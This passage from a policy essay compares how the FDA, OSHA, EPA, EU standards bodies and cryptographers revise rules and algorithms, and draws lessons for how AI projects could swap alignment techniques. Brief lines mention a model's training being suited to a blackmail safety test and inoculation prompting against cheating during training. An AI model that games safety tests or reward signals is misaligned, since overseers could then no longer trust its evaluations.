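The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to two percentage points, which makes 88% the minimum. A retrained version has fewer false alarms and detects 89.5%, with a margin of error that puts the true rate between 88.4% and 90.6%. Even the low end is above the minimum, so the maker can release this version without asking the FDA. Another version detects 89%, but its true rate could be anywhere from 87.2% to 90.8%. Because that range extends below 88%, the maker has to record a failure and keep the old version in use.

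Now suppose the retrained model can also predict an emergency before it begins. The plan doesn't mention prediction or say how to test it, so the maker has to submit a new application before advertising this ability. In another of the FDA's examples, a company makes exactly the change its plan describes but has to use a different standard for the correct answers in testing, so it also has to apply again. Selling a device that departs from its plan can break the law, and changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes.

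The FDA keeps its veto under this system, but uses it before anyone has built the new version. An AI company's board could approve a similar plan for alignment techniques. The plan might let staff replace one post-training method with another if the new model did better on unseen safety tests and lost no more than a set amount of general ability. In the invented project described earlier, the slow arrangement took 100 days, 45 of them for committee reviews. If the committees had approved such a plan beforehand and one person needed two days to check a method against it, the total would be 57 days.

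### How companies have used the plans

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from chest scans, is one of the few programs with published results for an update. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which adds another type of neural network and also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. This is a fairly large technical change, so a plan can cover more than retraining the same model on new data.

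Researchers tested the old and new versions of the program on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version identified 44.6% of those 83, compared with 41.0% for the old one, a difference of three patients. It also correctly cleared 88.0% of patients without the disease, compared with 86.6%. Neither improvement was statistically significant, but the plan only required the new version to be no more than ten points worse, a generous margin for a test that already misses more than half of cases. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the program.

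*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. They could not identify what kept companies from using the plans.

Other researchers have counted more plans than Dabek. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans that the FDA cleared in 2025. Those two groups total 50, already more than Dabek's total for three years. The FDA's public records may be part of the reason the counts differ, since the radiology review found that the agency's database and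 its summaries of individual devices disagreed for nine of 34 devices. Use seems to be growing, but people outside the agency can't say exactly how fast.

The radiology review also found no public summary that committed a maker to continuous monitoring or specified what drop in performance would trigger retraining. A pre-approved plan permits updates but doesn't necessarily require them, so a company could keep a poor version on the market for years. An AI project with pre-approved techniques could similarly keep using its first choice.

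### Changes that nobody foresaw

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the maker can test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan doesn't allow a maker to replace its model without restriction or put the device to new uses. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts changes that a company defines in advance, but doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

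This is a serious limit for alignment techniques, because some of the most useful ones are surprising. Hardly anyone writing a plan in early 2025 would have listed inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that cheating is acceptable. A broader plan might have covered it by allowing any change to the training prompts that passed the tests. But the broader the plan, the more the board must rely on those tests, and a reviewer might reasonably refuse to approve a method that nobody has described.

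General-purpose language models are also harder to test than a device with one job. The alarm software either detects an emergency or doesn't, so a plan can set a pass mark for it, but no single figure covers everything a chatbot might say. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices but apparently none that used generative AI.

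### How a change midway can spoil the test

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, reports that researchers modify between 34% and 59% of protocols after ethics approval, and that many published trials differ from their original plans, sometimes in the main outcome. Suppose a trial of an ineffective drug measures five independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level. If researchers pick the best-looking outcome as the main one after seeing the results, their chance of finding a significant effect rises from 5% to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

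Comparing patients from different periods can also mislead researchers. For example, the death rate among patients on usual care might fall from 30% in April to 20% in June because doctors have learned more about the disease. A useless drug added to the trial in June would then seem to prevent a third of deaths if researchers compared its patients with those on usual care in April. RECOVERY avoided this by comparing patients on each treatment with patients who could have been assigned to it but received usual care instead.

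AI projects face both problems. A team that switches techniques because a model did badly on a safety test may judge the switch by the same test, but the new technique may only be better suited to that test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's training was to the blackmail test. A project that compares this month's model with last month's may also credit a new technique with gains that came from better data or a stronger base model. It can avoid the second mistake by training one more model with the old technique on the new base, but this takes up processors the team would rather use for something else.

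The first mistake is harder to avoid when changes are frequent. If Fibresolve's makers judged every future version on the same 300 patients, they would gradually select for versions that suited those patients. They would need new patients with doctor-confirmed diagnoses for each update. An AI project that changes techniques every few weeks would likewise need a steady supply of unused tests.

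## How public bodies update workplace, air-quality and AI standards

Most US limits on chemicals in workplace air date from 1971. Unions, health professionals and the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, have all supported updating them, but the agency responsible has replaced only a few. A different agency sets the limits on outdoor air pollution and has changed some of them several times. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of vetoes from the effect of the burden of proof, which determines whether supporters or opponents of a change must produce the evidence.

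### Limits from 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets limits on workplace exposure to chemicals. When Congress created OSHA, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing standards without public comment. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) explains that about 400 of the limits came from a list that an association of industrial hygienists drew up in 1968. These limits mostly reflect a chemical's immediate effects and leave out newer research on illness from long exposure at lower concentrations.

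Any later change needs much more evidence. In the 1970s OSHA lowered the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It had no evidence of a safe level, so it chose the lowest limit employers could feasibly meet. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. The leading opinion held that OSHA first had to show a significant risk to workers at the old limit, because the burden of proof normally falls on whoever proposes a rule. It suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand risk of death significant, and OSHA has since treated that risk, measured over a 45-year working life, as clearly significant.

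A risk of that size is hard to observe directly. Suppose a disease normally kills 10 in every 1,000 people, and exposure to a chemical raises this to 11. Among 10,000 exposed workers, the expected number of deaths would be 110 instead of 100, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 10 in either direction. OSHA therefore has to estimate the risk from data on people or animals with higher exposures and defend each assumption. It did not issue a new permanent benzene standard until 1987.

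### An attempt to update 428 limits at once

In 1989 OSHA tried to deal with 428 substances in a single rule (OSHA, 1993). It lowered the exposure limits for 212, set first limits for 164, left 51 unchanged and raised one.

OSHA's staff used the hygienists' 1987–88 list to choose the substances. For most, they did not calculate the size of the risk. They looked for studies that found harm below the existing limit, then often set the new limit lower still to leave a margin of safety. They discussed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms about the cost. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 683 deaths a year.

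Some companies sued because they thought the rule covered too many substances for anyone to comment on properly. Unions sued because they thought several limits were too weak. Together they challenged only 23 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428. The judges held that OSHA had to explain, for each substance, how serious the risk was and why it had chosen that limit. It also had to show that each affected industry could meet the limit and afford to do so, since an average for a whole sector could hide an industry that the rule would ruin.

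The judges had reason to object to safety margins that OSHA had not explained, but their requirement made a general update nearly impossible. OSHA issued 23 significant health standards between 1981 and 2010, and at that rate it would need about 490 years to set the 376 new and lower limits one at a time.

OSHA tried again in 1995 with 60 substances, which it cut to 20 and then to seven. At a 1996 meeting, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's approach. After several years of research, the agency dropped the project, partly because companies had already reduced exposure to some of the seven chemicals on their own. For others, OSHA could not spare the staff and money to finish the analysis.

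### How long a standard takes

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that they took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The slowest took 19 years, and the fastest, the 1989 update that the court later threw out, took 15 months.

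Extra steps cause some of the delay. Consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months, and getting permission from the White House budget office to survey an industry takes at least a year. OSHA's leaders typically stay for about three years, so an average standard needs the support of about three successive leaders. In the late 1990s the agency put nearly 50 staff, instead of the usual five, on a rule about strain injuries. Work on other standards suffered, and Congress then cancelled the rule.

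Silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs, shows how the delays add up.

| Year | Step in the silica rule |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Government researchers recommend a lower limit |
| 1997 | OSHA begins work on the eventual rule |
| 2003 | OSHA consults small businesses |
| 2011 | OSHA sends a draft to the White House budget office |
| 2013 | OSHA publishes the proposal |
| 2016 | OSHA issues the final rule |
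| 2017 | A federal appeals court upholds it |

In 2012 a witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, that OSHA estimated the limit recommended in 1974 would have prevented 60 deaths a year. Over 41 years, that comes to nearly 2,500 deaths. The White House reviewed the draft for about two and a half years, a delay that worked much like a veto. But OSHA had already spent 14 years preparing the draft, partly because it had to assemble so much evidence and partly because of other priorities.

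### Why vetoes explain only part of the delay

An OSHA limit has to get past the Secretary of Labor, the White House budget office and, if anyone sues, the courts. Congress and the president together can also cancel it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faces almost the same veto players when it regulates air pollution, but it doesn't always have to prove as much. OSHA has to prove a significant risk each time it sets a limit. Congress listed 187 hazardous air pollutants, and EPA can set technology-based standards for their sources without first proving that each pollutant is dangerous.

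White House review may also delay rules less on average than the silica case suggests. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules, which found barely any connection between such reviews and how long a rule took.

The burden of proof can change a committee's decision even when its members and evidence stay the same. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 70% chance that a new alignment technique protects better than the current one. The current technique stays if supporters of the new one must show 95% confidence that theirs is better, but it is replaced if its own defenders must meet that standard. Under veto-player theory, the two cases would look the same unless the standard of proof were treated as part of the voting rule.

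Putting the burden of proof on those who want a change makes sense when the current method has already passed a demanding test. But OSHA adopted its 1971 limits in bulk, without the findings it now needs to replace any of them. An AI project could easily do something similar by choosing its first technique in a hurry, before it has good tests, and later demanding full validation of any replacement. It would be fairer to run both techniques through the same tests. The project could also let its approval of each technique expire after a year, so that supporters of the old one would have to produce evidence too.

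Emergency powers don't help much if using them requires the same evidence in less time. OSHA can issue a temporary standard immediately if workers face grave danger, but it must replace it with a permanent one within six months. It issued nine temporary standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts at least partly blocked five. In one case, OSHA estimated that a lower asbestos limit, in force for six months, would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the judges found the projection too uncertain. OSHA issued no more emergency standards in the following three decades. A company that lets staff add an urgent filter without full review should therefore require less evidence at first and allow realistic time to collect the rest.

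### Air-quality limits with a review date

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its national limits for six common pollutants at least every five years. EPA's research staff summarise the latest studies, and a panel of outside specialists, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, checks the summary and gives advice. Other officials then consider whether to recommend a new limit to the head of EPA, who decides. The committee cannot veto the decision, but officials who ignore its advice must do so publicly.

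Unlike OSHA, EPA doesn't have to show, industry by industry, that companies can afford its air-quality limits, because the Supreme Court has barred it from considering costs when it sets them.

A compulsory review presents officials with evidence they might prefer to ignore, but they can still keep the old limit. *NAAQS* (2026), by Jenner & Block, a law firm that follows these reviews, describes their status as of April 2026.

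| Pollutant | Year of current limit | Last five-year review completed |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2010 | 2018 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 |
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 |
| Fine particles (annual limit) | 2024 | 2020 |

EPA was late with the reviews of the first five, and it has a long record of missing deadlines under the same law. In *Deadline Citizen Suits*, Yeatman (2014) counted 200 duties with fixed dates under three Clean Air Act programmes from 1993 to 2013. EPA was late with 196 of them, by an average of 2,072 days, which is longer than the five-year review cycle. The count includes many duties besides the reviews. Yeatman worked for a free-market think tank that is critical of regulation, but he blames Congress more than EPA, because Congress set more deadlines than it funded. Each new limit also adds work, since all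 50 states have to submit plans for meeting it and EPA has to judge every plan, so six new limits could create 300 more deadlines.

The law lets private groups sue EPA when it misses a deadline. A judge will then reject any timetable slower than the agency could feasibly meet. Yeatman objects that national environmental groups bring nearly all these lawsuits and so choose EPA's priorities, while the states have no say. He is probably right that lawsuits distort the order in which EPA does its work, but EPA began several of its reviews only because it was sued.

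Evidence from OSHA also suggests that enforced deadlines speed up standard-setting. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards that GAO studied, and those nine took an average of 55 months, compared with about 100 for the others. The timetables may not explain the whole difference, because Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures.

By April 2026 nobody was suing over the overdue reviews. Jenner & Block attributes this to environmental groups' fear that the current EPA would reach conclusions they disliked. People who distrust the reviewers have little reason to force a review, so a safety team at an AI company might stop asking for a review of an alignment technique if it expected managers to use it to weaken the safeguards.

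### The fine-particle limit since 2020

Fine particles (PM2.5) can cause heart attacks and aggravate asthma. In December 2020 EPA finished a five-year review and kept the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The next administration reopened the question, and in May 2022 EPA published a supplement covering newer studies. The advisory committee agreed unanimously that 12 was inadequate, according to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026). Most members favoured a limit of 8 to 10, and a minority favoured 10 to 11. EPA chose 9 in early 2024, less than two years after the supplement.

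Industry groups and several states sued. In November 2025, after another change of president, EPA sided with them and asked the court to cancel the agency's own limit. It argued that the law required a "thorough review" before any revision and that the supplement didn't amount to one. The judges unanimously refused in June 2026. They held that the law requires a thorough review every five years but allows EPA to act sooner on the most relevant new evidence, because otherwise the agency could not respond promptly when the science changed (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

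EPA now has to justify any weaker limit through a public process, which helps protect the stricter one. But that process may have become easier. A lawyer at the firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the ruling also lets the present EPA reconsider the limit without a thorough review.

EPA has also been slow to apply the new limit. It missed the 7 February 2026 deadline for declaring which areas exceeded it. *EPA PM2.5 Ruling Sets 2027 Compliance Path* (Jones, 2026) reports that in July a federal judge ordered the agency to finish by 6 February 2027. States with polluted areas will then have to write cleanup plans. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, other business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review the June ruling. Much of the adoption lag here has therefore come after the decision to change the limit.

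### Rules designed for revision

Few regulators plan for their rules to change. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) use the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that commit in advance to re-examine a rule and arrange to gather new evidence for that review. Of the 32 candidate US programmes they collected, five qualified: the air-quality limits, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

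More than half of the 32 failed because McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that anybody had carried out the plan, or because it involved only minor rules. Some agencies had changed rules without gathering new evidence, while others had gathered evidence but changed nothing. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its rules worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had used a study to adjust a rule.

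The search was informal and mostly covered health, safety and the environment, so five out of 32 is not a reliable rate for government as a whole. The five programmes share two useful features. Someone outside the regulating agency, often Congress, imposed the arrangement, and the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule.

US aviation is a good example of that separation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The board was part of the transport department until 1975, when Congress made it independent after a controversy over faulty cargo doors. The board can't enforce its recommendations, but the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80% of them across all forms of transport. An AI project could similarly assign failure investigations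 to a team that has no part in choosing the training method.

McCray and colleagues also explain why agencies resist regular reviews. Companies may be reluctant to obey a rule that could soon change, officials worry about looking inconsistent, and the budget for writing rules is already small. Some companies may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that disrupts their plans.

The strongest argument for scheduled reviews is that they give researchers a reason to study the question. Once everyone treats a decision as permanent, few people will pay for evidence about whether it was right. Because reviews of the fine-particle standards were scheduled, Congress paid for extra research and EPA's advisers helped plan a ten-year programme. EPA moved from measuring all airborne particles to measuring those under 10 micrometres across, and then those under 2.5, as studies linked the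 smaller ones more strongly to illness. A project might likewise learn from a scheduled review of an alignment technique that it had been measuring the wrong failure.

### Has American rulemaking ossified?

Many legal scholars believe that US rulemaking has ossified, meaning that Congress, presidents and courts have added so many procedures that agencies can barely write or revise rules. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined how many rules the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990, and how quickly. It found relatively weak evidence that ossification was a serious or widespread problem. One department may not represent the others, but the volume of federal regulation is also evidence against the thesis. Federal rules contained about 600,000 restrictions in the late 1970s and more than a million in 2014, according to *Patience is still a virtue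 in the regulatory process*, a Washington Examiner opinion article.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in the study contradicts the theory. He criticised its data and the period it covered, and proposed measuring agencies against the deadlines Congress sets, which they rarely meet. That test is weak on its own, because agencies may miss deadlines simply because Congress asked for too much.

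Pierce has a better case on whether agencies can change their most important rules. An agency can issue thousands of routine rules while those stay the same for decades. Studies of finished rules also leave out rules that an agency abandoned, such as those for the seven chemicals OSHA researched in the 1990s, or was deterred from starting. OSHA officials told GAO that the 1992 ruling had discouraged them from combining many limits in one rule again.

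OSHA's figures partly support both views. Its standards took an average of 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, so they did not get steadily slower. But the number it finished fell from 24 to 23 and then to 10. An AI company that tracked only the average time to approve a change could miss a similar decline. It would also need to record which proposals staff withdrew and ask them why.

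### Europe's late AI standards

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to separate standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, which a joint committee of experts drafts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it has met the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise.

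The standards for the EU AI Act were due in August 2025. That April, Euronews (2025) reported that they would not be ready until 2026. Smith, in a newsletter on AI standards, says they are late because the work is complex, some of the Act's requirements are new, and one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory has to reach consensus.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked the committee in October 2025 to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already working on them. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Fewer drafters should find it easier to agree, but they may represent fewer interests. The European Ombudsman had already received a complaint about the committee's transparency and the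 mix of experts on it.

The delay also postponed some of the law's duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with a latest start date for each group of systems. Without those dates, anyone able to slow the committee could have postponed the duties indefinitely. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the resulting amendment had come into force. The amendment moved the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

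### Do late standards freeze methods or leave them open?

When there is no listed standard, a company can use any method that meets the Act's requirements. This leaves room for new techniques, but the company has to prove compliance without an agreed procedure. A large developer can pay lawyers and engineers to do that, while a smaller one may delay its product or copy its competitors' methods. Such copying could entrench a method before any standards body has approved it.

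The risk of freezing methods is greater once a standard exists. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. It can still legally switch to a better method outside the standard, but it must then prove compliance itself. As with company safety policies, the risk is smaller if the committee sets rules for outcomes instead of methods. Delays can increase the risk, because a standard based on the methods of 2025 would already be three years old when the last of the high-risk duties begin.

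The direct effect on alignment techniques should be limited, since the high-risk duties mainly concern particular uses of AI. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including disclosing changes to their safety frameworks. But a company that sells a language model for recruitment may want its training methods to fit its customers' standards.

Hundreds of OSHA's requirements refer to or draw on about 200 standards that industry bodies wrote, and GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since OSHA first adopted them. The law that created the agency doesn't explicitly require it to keep them up to date. The Commission could reduce the risk of its own listings becoming outdated in the same way by giving each one an expiry date when it first publishes it. Companies that still relied on a listed method after that date would have to justify it themselves.

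## Replacing weakened cryptography

Once researchers publish a better attack on a cryptographic algorithm, criminals and foreign governments can use it too. This makes replacing the algorithm more urgent than updating a workplace exposure limit, which can stay out of date for decades without most people noticing. Thousands of organisations have to make the replacement while their systems keep running, and nobody has the authority to make them all do it.

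### What the algorithms do

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length that works like a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. SHA-1, a hash function the US government published in 1995, produces 160 bits, usually written as 40 characters. Digital signature software signs a document's hash instead of the whole document. If an attacker can make a harmless document and a harmful one with the same hash, which cryptographers call a collision, a signature on the first is also valid for the second.

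There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash. Security depends on nobody being able to find such a collision. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because there are so many possible pairs. For the same reason, finding a SHA-1 collision by guesswork takes about 2^80 tries instead of 2^160.

A public-key algorithm uses a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The holder can also sign messages with the private key, and others can check the signatures with the public key. RSA, the best-known public-key algorithm, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying 61 by 53 is easy, but recovering those two numbers from 3,233 takes longer, and for numbers hundreds of digits long the published methods are too slow to be practical on ordinary computers. A large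 enough quantum computer could break both RSA and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography. Post-quantum algorithms rely on other mathematical problems, which researchers expect to resist both ordinary and quantum computers.

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser uses both kinds of algorithm to check the site's certificate, a signed statement that the site is genuine. The bank has to stay open while engineers replace one of these algorithms. For a time it has to serve customers whose software supports only the old one, and it may need the old one for years to check old signatures.

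### SHA-1 from 2005 to 2030

In February 2005 the mathematician Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced a way to find SHA-1 collisions in about 2^69 steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than guessing would take. Nobody had yet run that many steps, but attacks usually improve. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for US federal agencies, told agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010, and later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

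| Date | Step | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Researchers publish a theoretical attack | Nobody yet |
| 2011 | NIST formally discourages SHA-1 | Federal agencies |
| End of 2013 | NIST disallows most new SHA-1 signatures | Federal agencies |
| 2013–14 | Browser makers announce a cut-off | Site owners and the companies that issue certificates |
| January 2016 | Industry rules forbid new SHA-1 certificates for websites | Companies that issue certificates |
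| Early 2017 | Browsers start to reject the remaining certificates | Site owners who had not switched |
| February 2017 | Researchers demonstrate a collision | Anyone still relying on SHA-1 signatures |
| December 2022 | NIST announces full retirement | Makers of cryptographic products |
| End of 2030 | The retirement takes effect | Federal agencies and their suppliers |

Official advice had little effect on the wider web. Early in 2014, just after the federal ban, the internet survey company Netcraft found that the great majority of website certificates still used SHA-1, including one of NIST's own. In August 2015, NIST had to tell federal agencies again to stop using SHA-1 for signatures (NIST, 2022).

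NIST's full retirement of SHA-1 will take effect almost 26 years after the first attack, and nearly 14 years after researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash. Such a collision doesn't endanger every use of a hash function, which makes the delay less reckless than it sounds. SIDN's *NIST fully retires the SHA-1 hash function* explains that the 2022 decision covered the remaining uses, such as hashing passwords and authenticating messages with a shared key. The penalty is also stronger than before, since the federal government will not buy cryptographic products that still use SHA-1 after 2030, according to Vumetric's *NIST Retires SHA-1 Cryptographic Algorithm* (2022).

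### What the browser makers' deadlines achieved

Microsoft announced in November 2013 that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates for websites in 2017. In September 2014, Google said that Chrome would soon show a weaker security indicator for sites whose SHA-1 certificates expired in 2017 or later, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced similar plans. Site owners who kept using SHA-1 certificates would lose visitors. By October 2016, fewer than 1% of Firefox's encrypted connections used SHA-1 certificates, according to Mozilla.

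Most of the web had therefore switched before anyone demonstrated a collision. SecurityWeek dates the end of new SHA-1 certificates to 1 January 2017, but the industry's ban on issuing them began a year earlier. The 2017 date was the deadline for accepting them.

The browser makers succeeded partly because there were few of them and each controlled something every website needed. They could also enforce the ban on new SHA-1 certificates. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese certificate issuer, had backdated some certificates to avoid it. Mozilla, Apple and Google stopped trusting WoSign's new certificates, which ruined its business in website security.

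The comparison with NIST is a little unfair, because the browser makers acted later, when far more software supported the replacement, SHA-256. Even so, Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, estimated in late 2015 that the change would cut off about 37 million people with old devices, many of them in poorer countries. In 2016, Mozilla allowed an exception for a payment company that hadn't updated thousands of its card terminals. A firm deadline speeds up a change by making the least prepared people bear more of the burden.

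### How a change can stall without a veto

Any website owner could delay part of the move away from SHA-1 by waiting for others, though none could have stopped it alone. Site owners didn't want to adopt a new certificate that some visitors' browsers couldn't read, and browser makers were reluctant to reject SHA-1 certificates while most sites still used them.

Suppose a connection depends on five pieces of equipment with different owners, and 90% of each kind can handle a new algorithm. If the owners upgrade independently, only about 59% of connections can use it (0.9^5). The old algorithm would have to stay available for the other 41%. You can't find this problem by counting veto players, because it can occur even when every owner supports the change.

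The large number of cryptographic products makes replacement more work. Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) gives the number of cryptographic modules in NIST's validation programme as 2,272. Some software is also built around a single algorithm. Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, appeared in 2005 with SHA-1 built into how it identified every file, and had no alternative until 2020.

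AI companies avoid most of this delay with models they run themselves, but not when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer that later finds a better alignment technique can release a new version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Business customers can cause a milder delay by asking to keep an old model because they have built and tested products around it.

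### Building systems so that algorithms can change

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without disrupting the system or leaving it insecure. NIST's 2025 white paper on the subject recommends, for example, that programmers have applications request signatures from a separate library, so that only the library has to change when the algorithm does. It also recommends that organisations keep an inventory of where they use each algorithm, since they can't replace one they don't know they're using.

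Hardware needs spare capacity because post-quantum keys and signatures are often much larger than the ones they replace. The NSA (2026), the US intelligence agency that sets security rules for classified networks, asks for enough memory and processing power to run future algorithms. It warns that some devices can't be updated. A chip may contain a permanent check that accepts only software signed with one algorithm, so the owner has to replace the hardware to change algorithms. Such a check resembles an alignment technique that has to shape pretraining from the start.

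Agility also helps if the replacement turns out to be weak. In 2022 two researchers took about an hour on a single processor core to break SIKE, a candidate NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. In 2025 NIST chose the HQC algorithm as a backup for its main method of agreeing on keys because HQC relies on different mathematics.

Some systems combine an old and a new algorithm during the transition, so that an attacker has to break both. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST has confirmed a way for validated products to do this. Designers can combine the algorithms so that a failure of one doesn't weaken the other. The dispatcher experiment showed that combining training methods carries no such guarantee.

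### Downgrade attacks

A system that can use several algorithms needs a way to choose one. On the web, the browser sends a list of the algorithms it supports and the server picks one. In a downgrade attack, somebody who controls the network between them interferes with this choice so that the browser and server use a weaker algorithm than they otherwise would.

Researchers disclosed two attacks of this kind in 2015, FREAK and Logjam. Both exploited deliberately weak options from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong cryptography. The government relaxed those rules around 2000, but many servers still accepted the old options 15 years later. FREAK's discoverers found them on more than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates. Hardly anyone had used these options for years, so server owners saw no reason to remove them, but an attacker could still make a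 connection fall back to them.

The browser and server checked for tampering at the end of their negotiation. But the check relied on keys from the method they had just agreed on, so an attacker who could break a weak method quickly enough could also forge the check. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the web's main security protocol, removed many old options and made the server sign a record of the whole negotiation. The connection now fails if an attacker changes the browser's list of supported methods.

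### Replacing whole versions

Some designers respond to downgrade attacks by removing the choice of algorithms. WireGuard, a program for private network connections that Jason Donenfeld introduced in the 2010s, uses one fixed set, so an attacker can't push a connection towards a weaker option. If one of the algorithms fails, WireGuard's developers have to release a new version, and users at both ends of a connection have to install it.

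Fixed algorithms make a program simpler to check, and they suit a company that controls both ends of its connections. They are harder to use on the open web, where a bank can't update all of its customers' devices on the same day. If the bank accepts both the old and new versions for a year, its servers and customers' devices must negotiate which one to use, and that negotiation also needs protection.

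Replacing whole versions can also be slow. Some network equipment unexpectedly blocked TLS 1.3 connections because they used an unfamiliar version number, so the designers had to make the new version look like the old one. Google later had Chrome regularly include meaningless options in the lists it sends to servers, so that equipment that couldn't handle new values would fail early, while it was still easy to fix. An AI project could similarly practise changing techniques on a small model every few months, since it might otherwise discover in an emergency that its data pipeline works with only one method.

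AI companies already mostly replace alignment techniques when they release a new model version, as OpenAI did with safe completions in GPT-5. This lets them test the new training together with the rest of the model, which is safer than letting staff turn individual methods on and off in a finished system. A project could shorten the wait by releasing smaller updates more often, as long as it tests each updated model as a whole.

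### The warnings of December 2026

Governments were preparing for quantum computers before AI found new weaknesses. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, after a public competition that began in 2016. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, set deadlines for federal agencies' most important systems. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that these deadlines are much earlier than the previous target of 2035.

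The order requires agencies to replace the algorithms used to establish secret keys a year before those used for signatures. The earlier deadline makes sense because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a better attack. But an adversary can forge a signature to gain access to a system only if it has a working attack while the system still accepts signatures made with the old algorithm.

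| Systems | Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New commercial national security systems | From 2027 | Able to use post-quantum algorithms |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 | Move to post-quantum standards |
| Federal agencies' most important systems | End of 2030 | Post-quantum key agreement |
| The same federal systems | End of 2031 | Post-quantum signatures |
| All uses under NIST's standards | After 2035 | Older public-key algorithms disallowed |

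The first row comes from an October announcement in which the NSA (2026) also said that older national security systems unable to make the change should be phased out by 2030. The last row comes from NIST's final transition report, described in EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Under that report, NIST will discourage RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030.

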